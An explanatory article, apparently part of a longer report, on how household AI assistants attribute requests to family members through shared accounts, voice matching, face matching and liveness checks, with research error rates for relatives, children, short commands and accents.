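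For some features, the household decides what unrecognized speakers can do. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, the people who manage a home can let unrecognized speakers, including guests and children, search its camera history. If Ana's family allowed this, one of Mia's school friends could ask the assistant what had happened in the house that day.

Amazon says that once deletion by voice is turned on, anyone with access to the speaker can ask Alexa to delete recordings stored under the account. Mia could order a games console and then have Alexa delete the recording of her voice. The order would remain in Ana's history, but nothing would be left to show who placed it.

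### One login, several profiles or separate accounts

Separate accounts give the clearest evidence of the three arrangements, but they don't remove the problem of the borrowed phone.

| | One shared login | Profiles in one account | Separate accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What signing in shows | Someone had the household's password | The same, plus which name someone picked | Someone had that person's password |
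| History and memory | Mixed together | Separate, but others can often open them | Separate, unless a family feature joins them |
| Payment | Usually one card | Usually one card | Each person's own card, or a family card |
| Typical mistake | Nobody can tell who asked | Someone uses the profile that is already open | Someone uses a device that is still signed in |

*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on AI assistants, points out that people with separate accounts may still be connected through a common memory or other shared background systems. For example, if Ana and Mia have separate accounts but the home assistant keeps one family memory, Mia's change of diet can still affect Ana's dinner suggestions.

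Current AI assistants differ a good deal in what they offer families. Google describes its home assistant as built for the entire household and the Gemini app as a personal assistant. In the home, up to six people can link their own Google accounts to the same speaker. A paid Google AI plan also covers up to six family members, whereas Anthropic has no household plan for Claude, according to Krater's *The Best AI Family Plan in 2026* (2026). (Krater sells a rival plan, so its comparison is hardly neutral.)

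ChatGPT began as a product for individuals, and OpenAI's terms forbid sharing an account. The company has introduced parental controls, and in July 2026 it was looking for a product manager for families, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's *ChatGPT yapay zekayı evlerin merkezine taşımaya hazırlanıyor*. Analysts expected shared family plans and child profiles, but neither was available yet. A customer who asked OpenAI for them in *A request for a family plan feature in ChatGPT* compared a shared login to a diary left on the kitchen table. Shared logins can also expose private information to strangers. In the Saudi study *Culturally Situated AI Safety for Youth*, people who had bought shared ChatGPT subscriptions through social media or local shops found intimate information from earlier users.

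Better family plans would reduce sharing, especially among people who share to save money. They wouldn't end it, because much sharing has nothing to do with lacking a separate account. Some children, for example, borrow a tablet when their own runs out of battery. Where sharing is a sign of trust, refusing can look like an accusation. Some people interviewed by Matthews and colleagues felt obliged to share more than they wanted to. One man, married for two years, said he and his wife were still working out how to share at all, "let alone worrying about sharing too much."

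Devices make this harder because they tend to give a borrower access to everything or nothing. Someone who borrows a phone for its camera usually gets the messages and the shopping app too. In a study of ten couples who lived together, Jacobs, Cramer and Barkhuus (2016) found that a choice between access and no access didn't match how the couples shared. Software can sometimes allow partial sharing. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT users can now share a scheduled task, and the recipient gets an independent copy and connects their own apps. Ana could give Ben her weekly grocery task this way without giving him her login.

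People may also share accounts to divide up work. One woman interviewed by Matthews and colleagues had set up her parents' phones and email, and did her father's online banking, with his permission, because he didn't use a computer. Lin and colleagues describe partners who answered each other's email when one of them was busy. In such cases the account name misidentifies who acted, even though nobody has misused the account.

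Partners who share an account can themselves lose track of who used it. One woman in the same study bought a strange item on Amazon without telling her partner, whose email address was linked to the account. When the confirmation arrived, he asked whether she had really bought it, and she thought he had probably suspected a hack. He could ask her, but an agent that had to decide before placing the order would have had only the login as evidence.

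## How voice matching picks a household member

Unlike a password or a nearby phone, a spoken request gives the system a recording of the person asking. Voice matching compares that recording with the voices of the people who have enrolled.

### From a recording to a name

*Improving Speaker Identification for Shared Devices by Adapting Embeddings to Speaker Subsets*, by Tan, Yang and colleagues at Amazon (2021), describes a procedure that starts with enrollment. Ana says a few phrases, and a neural network turns each recording into a list of a few hundred numbers that represents her voice. The network has learned from thousands of speakers to produce similar lists for the same person and different lists for different people, whatever words they say. The system averages Ana's lists and stores the result as her voiceprint.

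When somebody asks for headphones, the same network computes a voiceprint from the request. The system then compares it with every stored voiceprint, often by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. For two voiceprints a and b with n numbers each, the formula is:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, which is the square root of a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ². The score is 1 if the lists point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

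In a simplified example with two numbers per voiceprint, Ana's stored voiceprint is (3, 4), Ben's is (4, −3), and the request produces (4, 3). The score is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96 against Ana and (16 − 9) / (5 × 5) = 0.28 against Ben.

The system takes the member with the highest score and checks that score against the threshold. If the score is high enough, the system credits the request to that member, and otherwise it treats the speaker as a guest. Suppose that the three enrolled members and Dana, a guest, each make one request. With invented scores, the results might be:

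| Who is speaking | Score against Ana | Score against Ben | Score against Mia | Threshold 0.40 | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.58 | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| Ben | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.08 | Ben | Ben | Guest |
| Mia | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.53 | Ana | Ana | Guest |
| Dana | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.39 | Ana | Guest | Guest |

At a threshold of 0.40, the system attributes three requests to Ana, but only one is hers. At 0.50, it correctly treats Dana as a guest. At 0.60, it mistakes nobody else for Ana, but it no longer recognizes Ben.

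Changing the threshold can't make the system identify Mia correctly. Her voice scored slightly higher against her mother's voiceprint than against her own, and the system chose the name before it applied the threshold. A higher threshold can keep a guest out, but for Mia it can only replace the wrong name with no name. The fallback rule then determines what happens to her request.

The scores are not probabilities, so 0.57 doesn't mean a 57% chance that Ana is speaking. What counts as a high score also depends on the network. In one of the networks Tan and colleagues used, a score of 0.13 was higher than about 98% of scores between recordings of different people. A company that replaces its network therefore has to choose its threshold again.

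### Why a household is a special case

A household has only a handful of voices, which ought to make the job easy, and up to a point it does. Tan and colleagues simulated households with VoxCeleb1, a public collection of speech by celebrities taken from YouTube. When they drew the speakers at random, the equal error rate rose from 2.66% in households of two to 4.86% in households of seven. (Their equal error rate balances guests accepted as members against members whom the system rejects or mistakes for someone else.)

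But people who live together often share an accent and other vocal features, and because they use the smart speaker in the same room, their recordings have the same echo. A network trained to separate thousands of strangers has been trained on few differences this small. To simulate the problem, Tan and colleagues built harder households in which every two members had very similar voiceprints. The equal error rate was 3.32% for households of two and 7.87% for households of seven.

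Requests are short, too. The researchers cut every recording to two seconds to match what people typically say to a smart speaker, and "order the same headphones again" takes about that long. The system has little recorded speech to compare the request with, because few people would put up with a half-hour enrollment.

Voice matching is also less accurate for some families. In *Graph-based Multi-View Fusion and Local Adaptation*, another Amazon study, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2022) point out that networks trained mostly on majority speakers work less well for people with regional or non-native accents and for some age groups. They also simulated households of four, with only two enrollment recordings per person. A standard cosine method misidentified the speaker in 3.06% of requests when they picked the speakers at random, 4.69% when all four were men and 5.42% when all four were women.

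The people in these simulated families were mostly strangers to one another. A mother and daughter may be harder to tell apart than two unrelated women in the dataset with similar voiceprints.

### Learning from later requests

Ana may have enrolled with four phrases, but she makes hundreds of requests a year. Recordings of those requests could improve her voiceprint and keep it up to date as her voice changes, which matters even more for a growing child. Amazon uses recordings to update Alexa's voice models over time, but it doesn't explain how it chooses which recordings to use.

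Usually nobody tells the system who made the requests after enrollment, so it has to label them with its own guesses. These guesses can still improve its accuracy. In simulated households of similar speakers, Chen and colleagues found that a method using only the two enrollment recordings per person named the wrong member 7.88% of the time. When the method also labeled and used 320 more recordings per household, the error rate fell to 3.46%. Presumably about 8% of the new labels were wrong, but the correct ones more than made up for them.

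That is an average over many households, though, and a single wrong label can do real damage when the voiceprint rests on few recordings. Take Dana's request from the table. At a threshold of 0.40 the system credits it to Ana, and suppose that it also adds the recording to Ana's voiceprint. If the voiceprint was the average of n identical recordings, and Dana's recording scored s against it, an exact repeat of her request will now score:

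(ns + 1) / √(n² + 2ns + 1)

If Ana's voiceprint averages four enrollment recordings and Dana scores 0.46 against it, adding Dana's recording raises her score to 0.62. Dana would now pass as Ana even at a threshold of 0.60, which would have stopped her the day before. Each time she passes, the system may add another of her recordings, making the next mistake more likely. If Ana's voiceprint already averaged 50 recordings, Dana's score would rise only from 0.46 to 0.48. These figures assume that Dana's next request sounds exactly like the one added. No two requests do, so her score would still rise, but usually by less.

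Mia's voice is closer to Ana's than Dana's is, so Mia's requests are more likely than Dana's to be added to Ana's voiceprint by mistake. When that happens, Ana's voiceprint moves toward Mia's voice, and Mia's voiceprint doesn't get a recording that would have improved it.

One safeguard is to learn only from requests matched with high confidence. For their experiments on real customers' recordings, Tan and colleagues trained only on recordings whose best score passed one threshold and whose lead over the second-best score passed another. If the family's system required a score of 0.65 and a lead of 0.10, it would learn only from Ana's request in the table above. Mia's request had a score below 0.65 and a lead of only 0.04.

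The rule throws away the recordings the system could learn most from. When Ana has a cold, she will probably score too low, so the system never learns what she sounds like with one. Ben's request in the table would also fail, even though the system identified him correctly.

Chen and colleagues tested only recordings of household members, so their results don't show what happens when a visitor's speech, such as a carer's, becomes part of someone's voiceprint.

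A correction from the speaker is another source of labels. Apple's *Set up voice recognition on HomePod or HomePod mini* tells users to say "No, this is" and their name if Siri calls them the wrong one. A system could use the correction to repair a voiceprint, though Apple doesn't say whether Siri does. It would have to trust the speaker, and Leo could claim to be Ana as a joke.

### Fitting the comparison to one household

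In 2021 and 2022, Amazon's researchers tried tailoring the voice comparison method to each household. Updating a voiceprint leaves that method the same for every home.

Tan and colleagues gave each household a small extra layer that reduces the voiceprint to 32 numbers. They couldn't retrain the whole network for every family, because no family supplies enough recordings and storing millions of large networks would be impractical. They trained the layer on pairs of recordings from the same member, from two different members, and from a member and a guest. For Ana's family, the layer would learn to keep the features that distinguish Ana's voice from Mia's, even if those features are useless for telling most other people apart.

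The system then has two measures of similarity: the usual cosine score, C, and the distance between the two shortened voiceprints, D. It combines them as:

score = σ(w₁C + w₂D + b)

The weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b also come from the household's training data, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. As before, the system picks the member with the highest score if that score passes the threshold.

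In simulated households of two to seven similar speakers, the method cut the equal error rate by 45% to 71%. The largest cut was in households of five, from 5.29% to 1.54%. On Amazon's customer recordings, it cut the rate by 49.2%. That figure is less certain because some of the speaker labels were the system's own high-confidence predictions, but it suggests that the method works outside simulations.

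When the researchers trained one such layer on all households together, it did worse than plain cosine scoring, so the gain came from fitting each household and not simply from extra training. When they used the shortened voiceprints without the cosine score, results got worse in random households of six or seven. They suspect that the small layer is fitted too narrowly to its own household and that the general cosine score corrects for this, especially with guests.

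In the 2022 method, Chen and colleagues left the network unchanged and compared all of a household's recordings with one another. They treated each recording as a point in a graph and linked it to every other recording, with stronger links between more similar voices. The enrollment recordings already have names attached, and an algorithm repeatedly spreads those names along the links until every recording's label stops changing. A request from Mia might be slightly closer to Ana's average voiceprint than to her own, but still lie among dozens of recordings that are clearly Mia's. The graph method can use those nearby recordings, which a comparison with the two averages ignores.

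The researchers also adjusted the scale for judging how closely recordings match, basing it on the distances between neighboring recordings so that it is finer for a family with similar voices. With one scale for all households, the best version of the graph method had an error rate of 3.22% among similar speakers, slightly better than the 3.46% for simple self-labeling. With the adjusted scale, the rate was 2.41%.

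The 2021 method's 1.65% result for four similar speakers doesn't show that it beat the 2022 method, because the two studies chose their similar speakers by different standards and only the 2021 study included guests. Amazon mentions neither method in its public description of voice ID, so families can't tell whether Alexa uses either.

### Adding a face

The visible change in products since then has been the use of more evidence alongside the voice. Face matching works much like voice matching. A network turns images of a face into a list of numbers, and the system compares that list with the ones on record.

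Chen and colleagues had already tested voice and face together. Among similar speakers, the error rate was 2.41% with voice alone, 2.78% with face alone and 0.53% with both. Most of the mistakes involving faces happened when several people were in the picture and the software failed to detect the speaker. That could easily happen in Ana's kitchen at dinner time.

Apple's HomeView, a home display with a November 2026 release date, matches face prints and voiceprints against those of enrolled people and combines the results into one confidence score, according to Help Net Security's *Apple details Secure Exclaves, isolated runtimes for camera and microphone data* (2026). The matching happens in an isolated part of the device, which sends only the person's identifier, position and confidence level to the main operating system. The device discards the raw audio and video afterwards.

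Apple doesn't rely on this match alone for private content. HomeView shows someone's messages or calendar only if it recognizes their face and their paired iPhone or iPad has been unlocked recently, according to Biometric Update's *Apple details HomeView biometric security as anti-spoofing safeguards emerge*. The display has an ordinary camera without the depth sensing of Face ID, the system that unlocks iPhones, according to Appleosophy's *HomeView’s facial recognition explained in latest report* (2026). A photograph held up to the camera might therefore fool it. Biometric Update reports that an independent developer found signs in the software that HomeView checks for a live face and locks after three suspected attempts to fool it, but Apple's documentation doesn't confirm the limit of three.

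Amazon and Google also offer face matching. Alexa's visual ID works on Echo devices with cameras, and parents can create one for a child so that the home screen shows suitable content. Google offers Face Match on the Nest Hub Max display. According to Android Authority's *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant*, Google's home cameras can also use clothing and other signals to recognize people whose faces are hidden, on the more expensive subscription plan. Using clothing seems risky because a camera might mistake Mia for Ana when Mia borrows her jacket.

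Face recognition works only when the person's face is in the camera's view. If Mia calls out her order from the hallway, the system has to identify her by her voice.

### What Amazon, Google and Apple say about their systems

A household member can create an Alexa voice ID by reciting training phrases or during a conversation. Amazon's *What Is Alexa Voice ID?* lists personal messages, calendars and reminders among the uses of a voice ID. Amazon stores voice models in its cloud and keeps unused ones for no more than 18 months.

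Ana's privacy settings can also disable the feature. If she tells Amazon not to save any voice recordings, it deletes all the voice IDs on her account. If she has recordings deleted automatically after 3 or 18 months, voice ID may stop working, because Alexa may lose the recordings it used to create the model.

Google's Voice Match requires people to enroll separately in each language, so if Ana speaks both English and Spanish to the speaker, she has to teach it her voice twice. Voice Match allows at most six people per home. For larger households, Google's *Turn on voice recognition with Voice Match* advises giving priority to people who need specific controls, such as children or guests. By that reasoning, Leo and Dana should have been among the first to enroll in Ana's home.

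Google's older version of Voice Match, for Google Assistant, stored voice models only on the household's devices, which sent them to Google for each comparison. The newer version, which covers a person's whole account, also stores them in the Google Account. Inactive models expire after 12 months, but Google keeps the recordings it used to train them. Turning Voice Match off for the whole account deletes both the models and the recordings, although a device must be online for Google to remove its model, and removal can take up to a day.

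Apple's HomePod speakers also recognize up to six people. According to Apple's *Set up voice recognition and Personal Requests*, each person turns the feature on from their own iPhone or iPad, with two-factor authentication enabled. Leo can't do this if he has neither device. Users also have to let Siri use iCloud, Apple's online storage.

The HomePod mini 2, from October 2026, can link a request to the recognized person's messages, calendar and reminders (Jadhav, 2026, *Apple HomePod mini 2 uses voice biometrics to personalize Siri AI*). A test version of Siri AI, Apple's newer and more conversational assistant, has since become available on it (T3, *Apple’s HomePod mini 2 now has Siri AI*).

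HomePod has two safeguards that involve the user's phone. For some requests, the user may have to authenticate on the phone first. HomePod also sends the phone a notification after carrying out a request that uses personal data, unless the user has turned these notifications off. If HomePod mistook Mia for Ana and read out Ana's calendar, a notification on Ana's phone would at least give her a chance to notice.

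All three companies have acknowledged that recognition can fail, but their warnings about similar voices have become harder to find. In 2024, Google warned on a help page that "a voice that sounds like yours" might be able to send an email or view a calendar. By August 2026, the line was no longer there. Google has also warned more generally that a device may give out personal information if it mistakes someone else's voice, or a recording, for the user's.

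Apple once cautioned that Siri "might have trouble telling the difference between children or people with similar voices," according to GearBrain's *Apple HomePod*. MacRumors' *How to set up HomePod multi user voice recognition* mentions a similar caution about young children. Apple's current setup page says only that Siri might occasionally ask who is speaking. It does suggest that a person who has enrolled the same voice on two accounts turn recognition off on one of them. If Mia and Ana did that, one of them would lose recognition.

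Amazon warns that Alexa may not always recognize a child's voice, and that when it doesn't, the child gets the adult version without the parental controls. So a voice ID for Leo would not reliably stop him from ordering things. Turning on the children's version for the whole speaker would, but Ana and Ben would get it too.

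## How often voice matching mistakes one relative for another

Amazon's researchers built their hardest test households from celebrities who happened to sound alike. Testing whether relatives are even harder to tell apart requires recordings of real families, and few exist. Mishra and Kinnunen (2026) used the largest available collection in *Kinship Verification Using Voice*. The best of the three voice models they tried had an equal error rate of 9.83% when the two speakers were relatives and 5.26% when they were unrelated.

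### Relatives compared with strangers

The collection, KAN-AV, consists of YouTube clips of actors, musicians, politicians and other public figures. Its makers identified relatives using Wikipedia and the film database IMDb. Mishra and Kinnunen kept only English clips with one speaker and without too much background noise. They also removed everyone who appears in VoxCeleb, because the three models were trained on it and might have performed better on voices from their training data. That left 6,056 clips of 592 people, of whom 305 belonged to 118 families and 287 had no known relatives in the collection.

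In each trial, a model scored how similar two clips were. For every pair of clips from one person or one family, the researchers drew ten pairs of clips from unrelated people with the same combination of sexes and the same age difference. Random pairing would have produced many easy trials, such as comparing a young woman with an old man.

| Voice model | Equal error rate, relatives | Equal error rate, unrelated people | Equal error rate, both together |
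|---|---|---|---|
| ReDimNet | 9.83% | 5.26% | 5.41% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 13.02% | 7.35% | 7.58% |
| WavLM-ECAPA | 21.36% | 17.45% | 17.57% |

The last column barely differs from the one before it, because relatives made up only 3.4% of the comparisons between different people. At any one threshold, the overall false accept rate is a weighted average:

overall rate = r × (rate for relatives) + (1 − r) × (rate for unrelated people)

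Suppose a system wrongly accepts 10% of relatives and 5% of strangers. If relatives make up 3.4% of comparisons, the overall false acceptance rate is 5.2%, which looks fine. In a home where relatives make up 80% of the other people talking to the smart speaker, the rate is 9%.

A company that set its threshold using only the combined figure would also set it too low for families. At the threshold that gives ReDimNet its combined rate of 5.41%, the model rejects 5.41% of genuine matches. Limiting false accepts among relatives to 9.83% requires a stricter threshold, which rejects 9.83% of genuine matches. At the more lenient threshold, the model therefore wrongly accepts more than 9.83% of comparisons between relatives.

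The gap between relatives and strangers is probably wider for people of the same sex, because the relatives include mothers and sons, and fathers and daughters, who are fairly easy to tell apart. The unrelated pairs are mostly of the same sex, because the researchers matched them to other pairs of clips, and in about two thirds of those, both clips were of one person.

A home speaker could attribute more or less than 9.83% of Mia's requests to Ana. It may make fewer errors because it has several recordings of each member, whereas each trial compared only two clips. It can also compare Mia's request with her own voiceprint as well as Ana's. Some people's clips were recorded decades apart, so the models also had to match people with much younger versions of themselves. But Ana and Mia may be harder to tell apart because they use the same speaker in the same kitchen, while celebrities usually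 speak into different microphones in different rooms. The firmer finding is that relatives were harder to tell apart with all three models.

### Sisters, brothers and twins

Two sisters or two brothers were easier to confuse than a brother and a sister. Voice matching is therefore less likely to confuse Mia with Leo than it would be to confuse her with a sister, even when he is older.

A second experiment in the same study gives some indirect evidence about mothers and daughters. Mishra and Kinnunen used the similarity scores to judge whether two different people were related. A low error rate means that the model detects a resemblance between relatives, which makes them harder to tell apart. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%. With ReDimNet, the rate was 22.1% for sisters, 25.6% for brothers, 31.1% for fathers and sons, 34.0% for mothers and daughters, and 48.0% for fathers and daughters.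 By this measure, mothers and daughters sound alike on average, but less so than sisters. The researchers warn against reading too much into the order, since earlier work on the same collection found fathers and sons easier to recognize as relatives than brothers.

Identical twins are the extreme case. Cavalcanti, da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the performance of automatic speaker recognition using twin speech*, recorded ten pairs of Brazilian brothers aged 19 to 35, first on the phone with their twin and then in an interview. The equal error rate between twins was 20% with five seconds of speech and 10% with 30 seconds. When the researchers compared all the men with one another, the five-second rate was 2%, because only 10 of the 190 possible pairs were twins. This average nearly hid the errors between twins, just as the kinship study's average hid those between relatives.

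In five-second clips, average similarity scores ranged from 0.31 for the least similar pair of twins to 0.69 for the most similar pair. One participant scored only 0.59 on average against other recordings of himself. A threshold low enough to recognize him reliably would usually let the most similar twins pass as each other.

An older study of 49 UK twin pairs found lower error rates. According to *Audio-Visual Kinship Verification* (2019), the rate was 5.2% for twins and 0.4% for all speakers, rising to 10.5% and 2.8% with short recordings. The Brazilian test was probably harder because it compared a chat between brothers with a formal interview, and people speak differently in the two. A household system has a similar problem if Ana enrolls by reading phrases aloud and then shouts her requests over the dishwasher.

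Vocal similarity seems to fall gradually as people become less closely related. *Automatic speaker recognition of Spanish siblings* compared identical twins, non-identical twins, other brothers and unrelated speakers. Average similarity fell in that order, according to a review by Cavalcanti and colleagues. The study had only eight non-twin siblings, so it provides little evidence of how much siblings vary.

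The same review covers two twin studies in which women were harder to tell apart than men. In the simulated households of Chen and colleagues, the error rate was also higher for four women than for four men. Voice matching may therefore confuse Ana and Mia more often than a father and son who sound equally alike to their friends.

### Children's voices

Most voice models are trained mainly on adult speech, and they do badly with children. Zheng, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *An Age-Agnostic System for Robust Speaker Verification*, tested models on recordings of American schoolchildren reading from a script, comparing each child with others in the same grade. The table shows the equal error rate for three versions of one model.

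| Speakers | Trained on adults | Then adapted to children | Combination of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 2, about age 7 to 8 | 31.75% | 8.55% | 8.55% |
| Grade 5, about age 10 to 11 | 12.55% | 3.60% | 3.60% |
| Grade 10, about age 15 to 16 | 6.15% | 3.20% | 4.00% |
| Adults | 0.80% | 7.01% | 1.89% |

An error rate of 31.75% is closer to guessing than to the adult result. Adapting the model to children greatly reduced its errors with them, but made its error rate for adults nearly nine times as high. The combined system avoids most of this increase by estimating whether a child or an adult is talking and giving more weight to the matching version of the model. Families like Leo's need something similar because parents and children share one smart speaker.

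Leo is the only young child in his home, so unless a friend comes over, the system mainly has to tell him from adults, which is easier than telling him from other eight-year-olds. The part of the system that separates children from adults was right about 99% of the time. That figure may be too high, because the children's recordings came from one collection and the adults' from another, and the system could have learned to recognize the collections. A smart speaker that recognized a child's voice could refuse to buy anything without knowing which child was talking. The same check would be less useful for Mia, because teenagers' voices are much closer to adults'.

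Children's voices also change quickly. Shetty, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Age-Related Robustness in Children Speaker Verification*, used recordings of the same eight children in each of grades 1 to 4. The figures below average their results by the time between the two recordings being compared.

| Time between recordings | Standard model trained on children | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
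| Same grade | 17.9% | 13.3% |
| One year | 30.8% | 24.8% |
| Two years | 36.6% | 31.7% |
| Three years | 34.7% | 32.6% |

With only eight children, the exact figures mean little, and the two-year rate is probably no worse than the three-year one. But the increase after one year is large, and the improved model only partly removes it. If Ana enrolled Leo today and the system never updated his voiceprint, it might have trouble recognizing him within a year. Updating the voiceprint from his later requests should help, provided the system still recognizes him often enough to collect them.

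Adults' voices change much more slowly, so Ana's voiceprint will probably still work when she replaces her smart speaker. In *VoxAging* (2025), which follows English and Mandarin speakers, the equal error rate with recordings ten years apart was 6.77% for women and 4.09% for men. *InterBias-SV* (2026) found almost no effect over shorter periods. Averaged over 12 models, its error rate was 16.8% with no gap between recordings and 17.6% with a five-year gap.

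There seems to be no good household error rate for voice matching when people have colds, sore throats or hoarse voices. A cold presumably causes more false rejects than false accepts, because it makes Ana sound less like her own recordings without making her sound like anyone else in particular. Someone whose voice changes permanently, for example after throat surgery, would need to enroll again.

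### Short commands, noise and television

"Lights off" takes about a second to say, and a second of speech contains few of the sounds that distinguish one voice from another. In *Beyond Short Segments* (2026), a standard model had an equal error rate of about 18% on one-second clips. A new method that supplements short clips with an archive of stored voice features reduced this to 8.3%, which is still high for a test on strangers.

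*Multimodal Speaker Identification in Classroom Environments* (2026) reports that, in noisy classrooms, a system's first choice was the right student for only 41% to 55% of turns shorter than three seconds. The right student was among its top five choices for 72% to 82% of those turns, so a system that can't name the speaker may still be able to rule people out. A home system should do better because a household has far fewer voices than a class.

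Some of the errors that noise causes are avoidable. In *Speaker Verification Under Real Classroom Conditions for English Speech*, Tabatabaee, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted a voice model to classroom recordings and cut the equal error rate by 24% compared with a standard model. The cut was 6% compared with a standard model that had also been trained on classroom recordings, so most of the gain seems to have come from training on similar noise. A company with many kitchen recordings could presumably reduce errors in kitchens by training on them.

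When other people are speaking, the system may also match the wrong voice in the recording. *Benchmarking Speaker Embedders in the Sub-Second Regime for Real-Time Voice AI Agents* (2026) describes agents on live calls that treat a remark from a relative or the television as something the user said. To keep the conversation flowing, such an agent has to decide who is talking from less than a second of speech, which is when voice matching is least reliable. An assistant that listens for follow-up questions without a wake word has to make much the same decision.

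Television can also wake a smart speaker by accident. In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) played TV shows, news and other audio to 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers, and found hundreds of sounds that woke a speaker without its wake word. Voice profiles don't prevent this, because a speaker has to wake up for visitors too. The matching step then has to handle an actor's voice as it would a guest's, possibly all evening. Amazon partly addressed the problem with a list of audio fingerprints that stopped its own commercials from waking the device. These tests are six years old, and newer speakers may behave better.

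### Accents and unequal error rates

In *InterBias-SV*, the average equal error rate was 11.0% when the models compared native English speakers with one another and 14.2% for one group of non-native speakers. The recordings came from different collections, and the 12 models varied widely, so accent may not explain the whole difference.

When the same models compared non-native speakers with native ones, the rate was only 8.4%, presumably because the accent helped to tell them apart. If Ana grew up in Madrid and Mia in Chicago, their accents may separate two otherwise similar voices. If everyone in the house has the same accent, the system loses that cue, and its model may also be less accurate for that accent.

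Using one threshold for everybody can also produce different error rates for men and women. *Fair-Gate* (2026) attributes this partly to models learning to use sex as a shortcut for identifying speakers. Removing every trace of sex from the voiceprint isn't a good solution because it can make the model less accurate overall. In Ana's home, the shortcut helps the model tell her from Ben but not from Mia.

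### How to test a household

Before 2022, companies sold voice matching to families, but outside researchers had no shared way to test it. *Baselines and Protocols for Household Speaker Recognition* (Sholokhov, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first open protocol. It simulates homes with 4, 6, 8 or 10 members and an equal number of guests. The system enrolls each member from three or four recordings, learns from a batch of unlabeled recordings of members and guests, and then has to recognize people from two-second clips. Every comparison is between people of the same sex, so easier male-female pairs can't lower the error rate. The protocol has separate error rates for confusing members with each other and for accepting guests as members.

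A model's score on a general benchmark is a poor guide to how well it will tell a family's voices apart. One model had an equal error rate of 0.90% on a standard VoxCeleb test. In the simulated homes, where recordings varied in room size, echo and distance from the microphone, its rate was 4.42% between members and 4.44% against guests, even though the speakers were unrelated.

A threshold chosen on one set of recordings can also fail on another. In another experiment, Sholokhov and colleagues tested systems that build voice profiles without enrollment by sorting recordings into one group per person. With a threshold chosen on VoxCeleb, one model had an error score of 4.55% on other VoxCeleb speakers but 27.42% in the simulated rooms. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) explains that a new microphone, language or recording procedure can shift the scores, so a threshold that worked in the laboratory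 may be wrong in a home.

Because the protocol includes guests from the start, it can also test whether learning from later requests is safe when visitors use the speaker, which Amazon's experiments left out. This learning seems to help a system that is already good, but it can make a weaker one much worse. One model's error rate between members fell from 3.75% to 3.03% after it learned from the unlabeled recordings, though its error rate against guests rose from 3.82% to 4.06%. With an older type of model, the error rate against guests rose from 9.64% to 17.57%.

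The number of members matters as well. *HyVox* (2026), a voice matching system for a low-power chip, was right about which member was speaking 99.6% of the time in homes of two and 94.9% in homes of 20. Against guests, its equal error rate rose from 5.5% to 13.2%. Guests are the bigger problem because a guest passes by resembling any one of the members. If a guest had an independent 3% chance of matching each member, the chance of passing as somebody in a home of n would be:

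1 − (1 − 0.03)ⁿ

That is 6% with two members and 17% with six. Real voices aren't independent, but the pattern is similar. With the threshold that suited two members, *HyVox* accepted 32.1% of guests in homes of 20, so its designers adjust the threshold whenever somebody enrolls. If Ana enrolls Leo and Dana, a system that doesn't adjust its threshold will become slightly easier for a visitor to fool.

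Neither household test includes relatives, and the kinship study doesn't simulate households. A test that could answer Ana's question would have to combine them.

| What the test needs | Why |
|---|---|
| Families living together, using their own speaker | Relatives at home share a room, a microphone and often an accent |
| Ordinary requests of one to three seconds | Longer recordings make the system look better |
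| Visiting relatives, carers and a television among the guests | A visiting aunt is harder to reject than a stranger |
| Repeated tests over at least two years | Children's voices change within one |
| A threshold chosen beforehand on other families | Nobody can tune the system to the answers |
| Separate error rates by relationship and age | An average can hide the hardest pairs |

Such a test would need many families, not just many requests, because some pairs are much more alike than others. Suppose it has k mother-and-daughter pairs who make m requests each, and let c measure how similar the results are within a pair, from 0 (no more than between pairs) to 1 (identical). In terms of precision, the test is worth about this many independent requests:

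km / (1 + (m − 1)c)

With 100 pairs, 50 requests each and an invented value of 0.2 for c, the 5,000 requests give about as much information as 463 independent ones. If the measured error rate was 10%, the margin of error would be about 2.7 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for 5,000 independent requests. Doubling the number of pairs would reduce it much more than doubling the number of requests from each pair.

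Amazon, Google and Apple don't appear to publish error rates for voice matching in customers' homes, let alone between relatives. The 2021 Amazon paper comes closest, but it gave only the relative improvement on customers' recordings, which doesn't show how often mistakes occur. For example, halving the errors could leave one mistake in 20 requests or one in 1,000.

### Recordings and synthetic voices

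A clear recording or a good synthetic copy of Ana's voice sounds very much like her. Schönherr and colleagues point out that voice profiles on smart speakers are meant for convenience, not security, because a recording or a similar voice can pass. Raising the match threshold may not help much, since a recording of Ana made when she was well could score higher than Ana speaking with a cold.

The usual defense is a separate check that a live person is speaking, often called liveness detection. *Sok* (2024), an overview of the security of voice-controlled systems, describes several approaches. Some detectors look for the distortions of replayed sound, and others for differences in pitch or in how a human throat and mouth shape speech. A system can also compare a request with stored earlier ones, because people don't repeat a sentence in exactly the same way. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your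 Identity* (2025) proposes a detector for smart speakers, which have several microphones.

It is unclear how well these defenses against recordings and synthetic voices work in homes. The makers of the main home speakers don't appear to publish how many of either their products stop. Laboratory results may overstate how well detectors work in homes, because a detector may do worse with a room or voice generator that wasn't in its training data. The household tests don't measure this either. Sholokhov and colleagues took some of their recordings from a collection made for research on replayed speech, but used only the genuine ones.

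A liveness check also makes mistakes, which add to those of voice matching. If voice matching fails to recognize Ana in 5% of her requests and the liveness check independently rejects 3%, about 8% of her requests will fail. Somebody who talks through a speech-generating device could fail the liveness check every time.

The check might help with voices from the television, since they come out of a loudspeaker, but it won't prevent mix-ups between Ana and Mia, because both are physically present.

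## What typing, viewing habits and writing style reveal

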